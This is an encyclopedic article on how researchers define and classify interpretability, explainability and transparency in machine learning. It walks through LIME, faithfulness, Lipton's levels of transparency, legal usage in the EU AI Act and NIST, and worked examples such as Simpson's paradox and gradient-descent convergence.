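# Taxonomies of interpretability and transparency in machine learning, and their criticisms

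## What do interpretability taxonomies classify?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model or its outputs. Some authors use "explainability" and "transparency" to mean the same thing, while others give them narrower meanings. Over the past decade, researchers have published dozens of taxonomies in this area, which sort models, or the methods for explaining them, into named classes.

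*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what developers measure, usually accuracy on test data, and what matters once people rely on a model. One example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, and measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

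### Three kinds of model

A trained model is a rule for turning inputs into an output. The inputs are features, such as a patient's age. The rule also contains parameters, and during training an algorithm searches for parameter values that make the outputs match a set of labelled examples. In a spam filter for comments under online videos, for example, the features record which words a comment contains, and the output is the probability that the comment is spam.

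A linear model gives each feature one weight and adds up the weights. In an invented example, the score starts at −2, gains 3 if the comment contains "channel" and 1.5 if it contains "visit", and loses 1 if it contains "song". A comment with all three words scores 1.5, which the logistic function converts into a probability of about 0.82. "Channel" adds the same 3 points whatever the other words are, so a reader can learn its effect from a single number.

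A decision tree replaces the sum with a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first might be "Does the comment contain 'channel'?" and, if it does, the next might be "Is it shorter than ten words?" Each answer leads down a branch, and the last branch ends in a leaf that holds a probability. Training picks the questions, their order and the probabilities at the leaves. To explain one output, a person reads only the questions along its path.

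A neural network computes intermediate quantities, called hidden units, between its inputs and its output. Suppose a small network has two. The first adds 1 for "channel" and 1 for "visit", subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero, so it is above zero only when both words occur. The second does the same with "visit" and "song". The final score is −1, plus 4 times the first unit, minus 2 times the second. No single weight gives the effect of "visit" on the score, because that effect depends on which other words occur. "Visit" adds 4 in a comment that also has only "channel", subtracts 2 in one that has only "song", adds 2 where both occur, and changes nothing where neither does.

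A patient reader can work through a network with two hidden units, but ResNet, a popular image classifier of the late 2010s, has about 50 million parameters and carries out some 10 billion arithmetic operations per picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018, *Explaining Explanations*). Researchers call such a model a black box, a term that covers two easily confused situations. The owner may keep the workings secret, or the workings may be open to inspection but too complex to follow. Speith (2022) points out in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that someone can have access to every weight of a deep network and still not understand it.

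### How LIME explains a prediction

One response is to leave the black box as it is and explain it after training, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a well-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey only of LIME variants.

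In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar works through an example with real YouTube comments. The black box is a decision tree so deep that it is less readable than a short tree. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99.

To explain that output, LIME makes variations of the comment by deleting words at random. It runs the black box on each variation and records the result. It also weights each variation by its closeness to the original, which in this example is the share of the seven words (counting the smiley) that remain.

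| Variation of the comment | Spam probability from the black box | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

Next the program fits a small linear model to these results, with one yes-or-no feature per word, weighting errors on close variations more heavily than errors on distant ones. The model's coefficients are the explanation. "Channel!" receives 6.18, and the other words that Molnar lists receive zero. A figure of 6.18 cannot be a difference between two probabilities, so its sign and its contrast with the zeros are more informative than its size. The result comes from the pattern in the table, where the probability is 0.99 for variations that keep "channel!" and 0.17 for those that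 drop it.

In symbols, let f be the black box, x the input and g a candidate from some family of simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a variation of x, and z′ is the same variation written as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each part kept and a zero for each part removed. The closeness weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In practice the three researchers cap the number of features because, they argue, no user could comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight were shown.

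LIME is "model-agnostic" because this procedure doesn't require access to the inside of f. It is "local" because the linear model only has to match f near x. The same procedure works on photographs if the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

The explanation depends heavily on the settings. Molnar shows a case in which changing σ reverses the explanation, and warns that a second run on the same input can produce a different one because the variations are random. The method also cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches will reveal why.

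### Surrogates, attributions and faithfulness

LIME's small linear model is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates a complex one, and its coefficients amount to a feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction into contributions, one number per input feature. LIME combines surrogates and attribution, but a method can use either without the other. A decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network is a surrogate that assigns no such numbers, while other methods compute attributions from a network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input) without fitting a surrogate.

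Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions. For instance, the user of a method may have to decide whether to represent an absent feature by a deleted word, a grey patch or an average value. Different assumptions give different answers. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

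In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that readers tend to merge. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When the classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. Snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf, but the classifier had relied on it. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

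The reverse combination, a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model produced its prediction, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives such an explanation along with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Faithfulness is hard to measure. Researchers can count how often a surrogate's outputs match those of the original model, a score called fidelity, but two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also tested LIME on models simple enough to check: logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that those models used. This is good evidence about small models, but the same check isn't possible for a deep network because nobody has a true list of the features it uses. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation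 simpler than the model must lose something, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, for a particular task or region of inputs, rather than label a method faithful or unfaithful.

### Five objects of classification

The spam filter and its explanation involve several different things that a taxonomy might sort:

- Models. A common division, which Lipton reports and questions, sets transparent models, whose workings a person can grasp, against black boxes.
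- Explanation methods, meaning procedures such as LIME. Some taxonomies separate methods that perturb the input from methods that exploit a network's internal structure, for example its gradients.
- The explanations that come out. Vilone and Longo, whose scheme Speith reviews, sort these by format: numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture.
- Ways of evaluating explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim, as Gilpin and colleagues summarise them, distinguish tests with real users on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and tests that put a formal measure in place of people.
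- People's needs. Lipton lists trust, clues about causes, reliability under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

Much confusion comes from mixing these up. "Interpretable" describes the model that does the filtering when it is applied to a linear spam filter, but when it is applied to LIME's output, it describes a second model, built to explain a filter that is still opaque. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, found the same confusion in a published taxonomy, which listed "hidden semantics" (a part of the network under study) with "rules" and "examples" (forms that an explanation can take). LIME is hard to classify consistently because it is a method that builds a model whose coefficients serve as the explanation, and different taxonomies do put it under different headings.

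### What a taxonomy is for, and how it can fail

The most obvious purpose of a taxonomy is to help people find their way around the field. Speith describes several hundred new publications a year, and knew of six papers from 2021 alone that proposed taxonomies of explanation methods. Newcomers want an overview, while practitioners want help choosing a method, which may require a different taxonomy. Speith thinks a taxonomy based on how methods work suits people who develop new ones, while one based on the kind of result suits people who must choose a method for an application.

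A taxonomy can also show where research is lacking. Gilpin and colleagues sorted research on deep networks into work that explains how a network processes an input, work that explains what information its internal layers represent, and work that builds networks that produce their own explanations. They found much less work in the second category than in the other two, and attributed this to the difficulty of evaluating such work.

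The most ambitious use of a taxonomy is to establish something about a whole class of methods without arguing it separately for each one. Søgaard observes, for instance, that any method for explaining single predictions can also characterise a whole model if someone runs it over a representative sample and aggregates the results.

The fullest account of the standards a taxonomy should meet comes from information systems. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. Every object therefore has exactly one characteristic on each dimension. A taxonomy fails this standard if its categories overlap or leave some objects out. Søgaard, who examined ten interpretability taxonomies, looked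 for two further faults, redundancy and inconsistency. A taxonomy is redundant if a method's class on one dimension determines its class on another. Søgaard argues, for example, that every model-agnostic method is post-hoc, so labeling such a method post-hoc adds no information. Inconsistency occurs when a taxonomy mixes unrelated distinctions on one dimension, or when two authors put the same method in different classes.

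A scheme can pass all these tests and still be useless. Nickerson and colleagues therefore also require a taxonomy to be concise, robust enough to tell its objects apart, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory, though they acknowledge that conciseness and robustness are in tension. They consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

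Speith is more lenient about overlap. Many explanation methods belong in several categories, and on this view the mistake is to present the categories as exclusive. How much overlap matters surely depends on the taxonomy's purpose. A newcomer loses little if LIME appears under two headings, as long as the author says so. But if someone makes a claim about every method in a class, the class needs an exact boundary, because a single misplaced method can refute the claim.

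## How do researchers define interpretability, explainability and transparency?

Sorting models by interpretability requires some agreement on what the word means, and in 2016 researchers had none. Lipton observed that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the term. Either everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it only looked scientific. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined. It had "no formal technical meaning" and covered several distinct ideas.

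Lipton divides these ideas into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is an understanding of how the model works, and Lipton distinguishes three kinds: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Post-hoc explanation is further information about a trained model, which can be useful even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

Human decision-makers are interpretable by the post-hoc standard but not by the standard of transparency. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but those reasons are a post-hoc explanation and probably don't describe what happened in the doctor's brain. People who call humans interpretable because they can explain their actions are therefore using the post-hoc standard. So are people who prefer doctors to neural networks for that reason, though some networks might also meet that standard.

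A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a single definition, which *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) records as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The definition is broad enough to cover both of Lipton's headings, but it doesn't specify who the human is. A linear model with twenty features may be clear to a statistician but meaningless to a patient.

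### A property of the model, or something done to it

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) complain that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They define interpretability, which they also call transparency, as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is an active characteristic and covers any action or procedure meant to clarify how the model functions. A short decision tree is interpretable as it stands, whereas a deep network isn't but may become explainable when someone applies a method such as LIME.

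They also consider who the human is. Starting from a dictionary definition of "explanation", they point out that the audience determines both which details are worth giving and whether those details make anything clear. Their definition of explainability therefore begins "Given a certain audience". Under this definition, a model is explainable only to a particular audience. They concede that this makes explainability hard to measure objectively, because the measurement has to establish whether somebody has understood something.

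The distinction between passive and active is less firm than it looks. The same survey also defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which makes explaining part of the supposedly passive property. Its definition of explainability refers to actions that the model takes, but when LIME is used, a person runs it and the model only produces outputs. The distinction is still popular. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review from 2026, adopts it, while acknowledging that a means of explanation can be built into a network's architecture.

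In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) also distinguishes interpretable from explainable machine learning, but as rival ways of building a system. Interpretable machine learning means training a model that people can understand, while explainable machine learning means training a black box and then a second model that imitates it. Rudin is responding to people who hope that explainable machine learning will solve the problems of black boxes in courts and hospitals.

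Rudin writes that an interpretable model's form is usually restricted to make the model useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. For example, developers may limit the number of features, or require the predicted risk to rise whenever a particular variable rises. The right restriction varies by domain, so Rudin holds that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition.

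Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count any means of simplifying a model or its outputs as a contribution to explainability. This conflicts directly with Rudin's view that an approximation should not be called an explanation, since it may match the black box's predictions while using different features. Rudin suggests the term "summaries of predictions" instead, as part of a wider case against post-hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions.

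### Explanations that nobody understands

All these researchers assume that a very complex network is hard to explain. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that this assumption is wrong, and that machine learning researchers have reinvented a concept that philosophers of science had studied for decades.

In Hempel and Oppenheim's 1940s account, explaining an event means deducing it from premises that include at least one law. For example, the movement of a steel bearing across a table can be deduced from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. A physicist could add the friction of the table and more detailed laws of magnetism. The result would be harder to understand, but the movement could still be deduced from the premises, so it would be no less an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues make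 the same argument for three other philosophical accounts, which base explanation on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms. They conclude that in each case, adding complexity does not make the event any less explainable.

They apply this to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast tissue density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in testing it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time. To explain why it put one image in the "dense" category, a person can list the network's architecture, all its weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The output follows from these by arithmetic, so the explanation is complete, but no radiologist could use it.

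What the radiologist lacks is understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable, and interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation. The process starts with one explanation and ends with another. They illustrate one way of doing this with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input:

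h(x) = |x|

If a user only cares about positive inputs, f(x) = x is a simpler explanation. It is "local" relative to h because it explains a subset of the outputs that h explains. LIME works similarly, except that its linear model doesn't match the black box exactly within the chosen region, but approximates it.

Pragmatist philosophers would reply that a list of weights which produces no understanding isn't an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that, on most current theories, understanding something means having an explanation of it and meeting a further condition, such as grasping that explanation. Someone who fails to understand may therefore have the explanation but not grasp it, as students often do. The philosopher Krishnan suggests that defining interpretability is misguided, and argues that there are ways to deal with opaque systems other than making them transparent. Erasmus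 and colleagues reply that this is no reason to leave the term undefined.

Erasmus and colleagues' reply to the pragmatists is consistent, but it makes calling a network "explainable" a very weak claim. They reject a rival theory, on which explanations are physical things, because it would automatically make every network explainable, and this isn't what people want when they call for explainable AI. Arguably, a list of weights isn't what they want either. Erasmus and colleagues would answer that these people have chosen the wrong word and should ask for understandable explanations. That may be right, but then their argument only renames the practical problem.

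### Attempts to fix the terms

Machine learning specialists had written the existing taxonomies without considering how lawmakers or sociologists use the same words, so Graziani and colleagues tried to settle the terminology across disciplines. In April 2021 they held an online round table with 18 invited experts, and the work that followed covered eight fields, including law, ethics, sociology and healthcare.

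Graziani and colleagues' review of earlier papers shows how confusing the literature is. They list six papers that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that distinguish them. They include Lipton's paper among the eight, but elsewhere in the same article they cite it as an example of using the words interchangeably.

Graziani and colleagues borrow their definition from mathematical logic, where to interpret a theory is to translate it into another theory while preserving the validity of its theorems. By analogy, an AI system is interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language that people understand, without affecting the validity of the system. This is stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition because it rules out a clear but false account. But Graziani and colleagues then relax the condition to admit approximations that preserve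 validity "as much as possible", and proponents of almost any post-hoc method could claim that it does this. Their final taxonomy also includes separate definitions for particular fields. In EU law, interpretability means supplying meaningful information about a system's logic and consequences, while in sociology it has to define a relationship of trust between human and machine. They say that they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another, and theirs records existing usage more than it sets a standard.

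Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish the two terms differently. They define interpretability in terms of a model's structure, as how far a person can understand or approximate the way it turns inputs into outputs. Explainability is the ability to connect that structure to what scientists already know. On this definition, interpretability depends primarily on a model's form and not on data, so Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. Formulas for the density of dark matter halos are interpretable but only partly explainable, because physicists know what each parameter does to the curve but can't say why the curve has that shape.

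This last example also helps answer people who think opacity is unique to machine learning. Gambhir and colleagues hold that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size, and that scientists should ask the same questions about both.

The claim about form suits Newton's law better than a neural network. By that claim, a trained network and a copy with random weights should be about equally interpretable, because they have the same form. Yet Gambhir and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability, the analysis of a network's computations as algorithms or circuits, as a major part of interpretability, and those circuits depend on the particular weights that training produces. Gambhir and colleagues do allow that special values, such as zero, can simplify a model, but a trained network differs from a random one in much more than a few special values.

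Other researchers use these two words in almost the opposite way. The 2026 review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* cites a proposal by Linardatos and colleagues that explainability concerns a model's internal logic and mechanics, and interpretability concerns the intuition behind its outputs. A physicist and a clinician could therefore agree on every fact about a model but disagree about whether it is interpretable.

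Ringer (2026), in *What Kind of Claims Are Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability?*, asks what sort of claim a person makes by using these words about a health AI system, rather than trying to define them. Calling a system transparent makes a structural claim about what people can inspect. Calling it explainable makes a relational claim that a specified class of observers comes to understand it. Calling it interpretable makes a functional claim that a person with limited capacities could in principle work out the output by following the system's procedure. These claims need different evidence. An auditor could check a claim of transparency by looking at what the developer has made available, but checking a claim of explainability requires finding out what the observers have understood.

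Ringer's approach has an obvious use in medicine. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a 2026 review of 33 papers, found that 29 of them raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or "explicability". This was the most common issue, and the papers' authors did not clearly distinguish the four terms. But Ringer's vocabulary conflicts with Lipton's. Ringer uses "interpretability" for the ability to work through a model's procedure by hand, which Lipton classes as a kind of transparency.

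### A network with published weights

Suppose a company publishes the weights and code of a large neural network, and nobody, inside the company or outside it, understands how the network arrives at its outputs. The definitions give these verdicts:

| Source | Interpretable? | Explainable? | Transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | At most in the post-hoc sense | Perhaps, by a post-hoc method | No |
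| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Only if someone can present it in understandable terms | No separate definition | No separate definition |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | No | Yes, if a method makes it clear to a given audience | No |
| Rudin | No | Only by an approximation that doesn't deserve the name | No |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes, if a method can produce a more understandable explanation | Yes | No separate definition |
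| Graziani and colleagues | Only if someone can translate its workings and keep them valid | Perhaps, by a post-hoc method | No |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Barely | Only where someone has interpreted part of it | No separate definition |
| Ringer | No | No, while no observer understands it | Yes, as far as the published parts go |

These researchers disagree about whether publishing the network's weights matters. Lipton's verdict stays the same, because nobody understands the mechanism any better than before. Rudin would still call the network a black box, because it is still complex even though it is no longer secret. Gambhir and colleagues hold that an inaccessible model cannot be interpreted at all, however simple it is, so publication moves the network from "not interpretable" to "barely interpretable". They compare such a network to a pseudo-random number generator. Anyone can read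 the generator's code and could in principle predict the next number, but in practice nobody can.

The sharpest disagreement is in the last column, where the same network is transparent by Ringer's definition and opaque by Lipton's. Lipton's definition concerns understanding, and Ringer's concerns access, for which "disclosure" is often a clearer word. A model can have either without the other. If a bank scores loan applicants with a secret five-line rule, its staff understand the rule completely, but the applicants can't see it. The bank could fix this by publishing the rule. Publishing can't make the network understandable, because its owner has already published everything and nobody yet knows how it works.

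Access is a matter of degree too. The German engineering association VDE quotes an ISO/IEC technical report that defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". If the company has released the network's weights but kept its training data secret, the algorithm is more accessible than the data. Clinical writers also often use "transparency" to mean access. *Is accuracy enough?*, a 2026 article on decision support in neurophysiology, uses the term for documentation and openness about a system's data, logic and evaluation.

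### Law and standards

The EU's AI Act uses "transparent" in more than one of these senses. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the binding articles, discuss general-purpose models released under open-source licences. Recital 102 credits such a model with "high levels of transparency and openness" if its weights are public, along with information about its architecture and use. Recital 104 calls this kind of model "transparent", while noting that its release may reveal little about the training data. Both recitals are about disclosure, so a network that nobody understands would qualify if it had a suitable licence and its weights and documentation were public.

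Article 13 sets a different test for high-risk systems. Their operation must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to the wording consolidated on 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The Act applies this requirement from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I.

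Like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, the article names an audience, but it mostly requires disclosure. Providers must supply instructions that state, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, its foreseeable risks and the hardware it needs. The instructions must also include, "where applicable", information that helps to explain or interpret outputs. Whether a network that nobody understands could comply seems to depend on what it means to interpret an output. Good documentation might be enough if it means knowing what a risk score of 0.8 implies and when to distrust it, but not if it means knowing why the network produced 0.8 for a particular patient.

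The recitals don't resolve this. Recital 72 says that high-risk systems should enable deployers to understand how the systems work, which is close to Lipton's sense of transparency. Recital 27, as the commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes it, combines traceability and explainability with telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what their rights are. Graziani and colleagues illustrate the gap between engineers and legislators by asking how transparent a car is. An engineer thinks of how the pistons drive the engine, while a legislator thinks of whether the driver has been told how to start, stop and steer.

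The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023) ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. This is close to the usage of Linardatos and colleagues, but the framework's explainability is roughly what Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability. ISO's technical specification TS 6254 (2025) has both words in its title and describes its subject as methods for achieving the "explainability objectives of stakeholders", who include academia, industry and policy makers. Like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, ISO makes explainability relative to an audience, so a system may meet the objectives of the engineers who maintain it but not those of a regulator.

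## What are simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency?

Lipton separates three levels of transparency because a person can understand one aspect of how a model works without understanding another. Simulatability concerns the model as a whole, decomposability its individual parts, and algorithmic transparency the training procedure.

In the 2016 paper, Lipton admits that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are meant to show what a model's parameters mean, which is also an aim of transparency. The version Lipton later published in *Communications of the ACM* keeps the division but omits the caveat.

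### Working through a model by hand

A model is simulatable if a person can use an input and the model's parameters to carry out every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton starts from the idea that people fully understand a model only if they can contemplate all of it at once, which suggests that a simulatable model has to be simple. This fits the common claim among researchers that linear models fitted with lasso regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero, are more interpretable than linear models that keep every weight.

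A linear model with three weights needs three multiplications per prediction, which a person can do on paper. A model with 3,000 weights needs 3,000 multiplications, which would take more than eight hours at ten seconds each. Each step is just as easy, but few people would call that a reasonable time.

Decision trees differ in that each prediction uses only a small part of the model. Each level of a full binary tree doubles the number of branches, so a tree of depth 20 has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Printed at 50 leaves to a page, it would fill about 21,000 pages, but a person needs only 20 comparisons to work out one prediction.

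| Model | Size | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 3 features | 3 weights | 3 multiplications |
| Linear model, 3,000 features | 3,000 weights | 3,000 multiplications |
| Full binary tree, depth 20 | 1,048,576 leaves | 20 comparisons |
| Network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden units, 1 output | 9 weights and 4 biases | 9 multiplications and 3 activation functions |

Lipton concludes that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation a prediction requires. Which one matters depends on what a person wants to know. If a bank uses a decision tree to assess loan applications, an applicant it refuses can follow the 20 questions that led to the refusal, but someone who wants to know every circumstance in which the bank would refuse a loan needs the whole tree.

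A linear model can also have one subtype of transparency and lack another. A spam filter may store weights for 3,000 words, but scoring a comment of seven different words requires at most seven of them, because absent words contribute nothing.

The network in the last row has six weights between its inputs and hidden units and three between the hidden units and the output. It also adds a constant, called a bias, at each hidden unit and at the output. Each hidden unit then passes its sum through an activation function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. Computing the network's output takes more work than computing that of the three-feature linear model, but far less than computing that of the model with 3,000 features.

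Lipton accepts that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human capacities are so limited that people could disagree about it only by several orders of magnitude. Lipton therefore argues that no linear model, rule-based system or decision tree is interpretable merely because of its family. A compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree, and they count a single-unit neural network as simulatable but exclude very long rule lists.

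### Parts that mean something

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model as the strength of association between a feature and the label. Because each input must make sense on its own, some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features are not decomposable.

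Lipton warns against accepting this notion blindly, because the weights of a linear model depend on which features the developer includes. The example is the association between vaccination and flu, which may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information about age or poor immunity. Invented figures for 1,000 old and 1,000 young people show how this happens:

| Group | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
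|---|---|---|
| Old | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Young | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

Vaccinated people have less flu in both age groups but more flu overall. Most of the vaccinated are old, and old people catch flu more often whether or not they have had the vaccine. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

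A linear model fitted by least squares to predict flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +7.2 percentage points. If the developer adds a feature for old age, the weight becomes −6 points, midway between the differences of −10 and −2 within the two age groups. Both weights are correct, but the first compares all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, while the second compares people of similar age. The phrase "the strength of association between vaccination and flu" describes both, so a reader who sees only the weight can't tell which comparison it makes. The weight's meaning depends on the other features, so a person can't understand the model one part at a time.

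In the flu example the misleading weight comes from an omitted feature, and a careful developer could add it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a case in which nothing is missing. Suppose that one microphone records a voice plus a background hum, and a second records only the hum. The best way to recover the voice is to subtract the second recording from the first:

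voice = 1 × (first recording) − 1 × (second recording)

The two weights are equally large, even though the second recording doesn't contain the voice. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that the problem also affects post-hoc explanation, because several popular feature attribution methods give suppressors nonzero importance.

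*Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) concludes from such difficulties, especially correlated features, that for interpretability, linear models should be treated like complex ones. This goes too far, since the weight of −1 has an exact meaning within the model. Raising the second input by one unit always lowers the output by one unit, whereas an input's effect in a deep network usually isn't constant. The examples instead undermine the claim that a weight also shows how a feature relates to the label in the world. That second kind of meaning is more useful to a doctor or a scientist, and Lipton implies it when he describes weights as strengths of association.

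Some later definitions of decomposability don't require a model's parts to be meaningful. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines a model as decomposable if its output is a sum or other combination of separate contributions, each from one input or from several interacting inputs. Every linear model meets this definition, even if nobody knows what its features represent.

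Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, also dropped the requirement. They noted that there was no standard protocol for measuring simulatability or decomposability, and wrote quiz questions to test both. A simulatability question might give people the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) and the values x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, then ask which of four numbers is closest to the output (here, −41). The decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether its value stays within bounds. The variables were bare symbols, so people could answer every question without knowing what the symbols meant.

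### A training procedure with a known result

Lipton defines algorithmic transparency as a property of the learning algorithm. The main questions are whether training will converge, meaning settle on a result, and whether that result is unique.

Take a model with one weight, which predicts wx, and two training examples. In the first the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. In the second they are 2 and 3. The total squared error is

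E(w) = (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² = 5w² − 16w + 13

The graph of this function, which researchers call the error surface, is a parabola with a single lowest point at w = 1.6. Training by gradient descent repeatedly moves w downhill by an amount proportional to the slope, 10w − 16. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, it halves the distance to 1.6. For example, w goes from 0 to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, or from 10 to 5.8 and 3.7. We can prove before training that w will approach 1.6 from any starting point.

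If we replace w with the product of two weights, u and v, the model predicts uvx. This is about the smallest possible network, with one hidden unit and no activation function. Its error is lowest whenever uv = 1.6, so there are infinitely many solutions, such as u = 1.6 and v = 1, or u = 0.8 and v = 2. The outcome of training depends on the starting point. If training starts at u = 0 and v = 0, the slope is zero in every direction and the weights never move, although the error there is 13 and the lowest possible error is 0.2. All the solutions in this example give the same predictions, but in networks with activation functions, training can also end at points that give different ones.

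According to Lipton, developers can prove that a linear model will converge to a unique solution even on datasets they haven't seen. This gives them some confidence that the model will behave as expected when a program retrains it on new data. The proof needs conditions that Lipton doesn't mention. For example, if the data record the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, infinitely many combinations of weights achieve the lowest error. Developers can restore a single solution by adding a penalty on large weights.

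Deep learning lacked this kind of transparency in 2016. Lipton wrote that nobody understood how its optimization procedures worked or could guarantee beforehand that they would succeed on a new problem. Theorists have since supplied partial guarantees:

- Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, proved the first convergence result for feedforward networks of any width or depth, with any starting weights and any dataset. The activation functions must be smooth and the steps small enough. The result is that the slope gets arbitrarily close to zero at some point in training. The guaranteed rate is slow for deep networks: after T steps, the smallest squared slope is at most proportional to 1/T^(1/L), where L is the number of layers. To make this bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps with two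 layers, and ten billion times as many with ten.
- Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, studied training with added random noise. They proved that the average error falls to a known floor, but their conditions require the width of each layer to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples.
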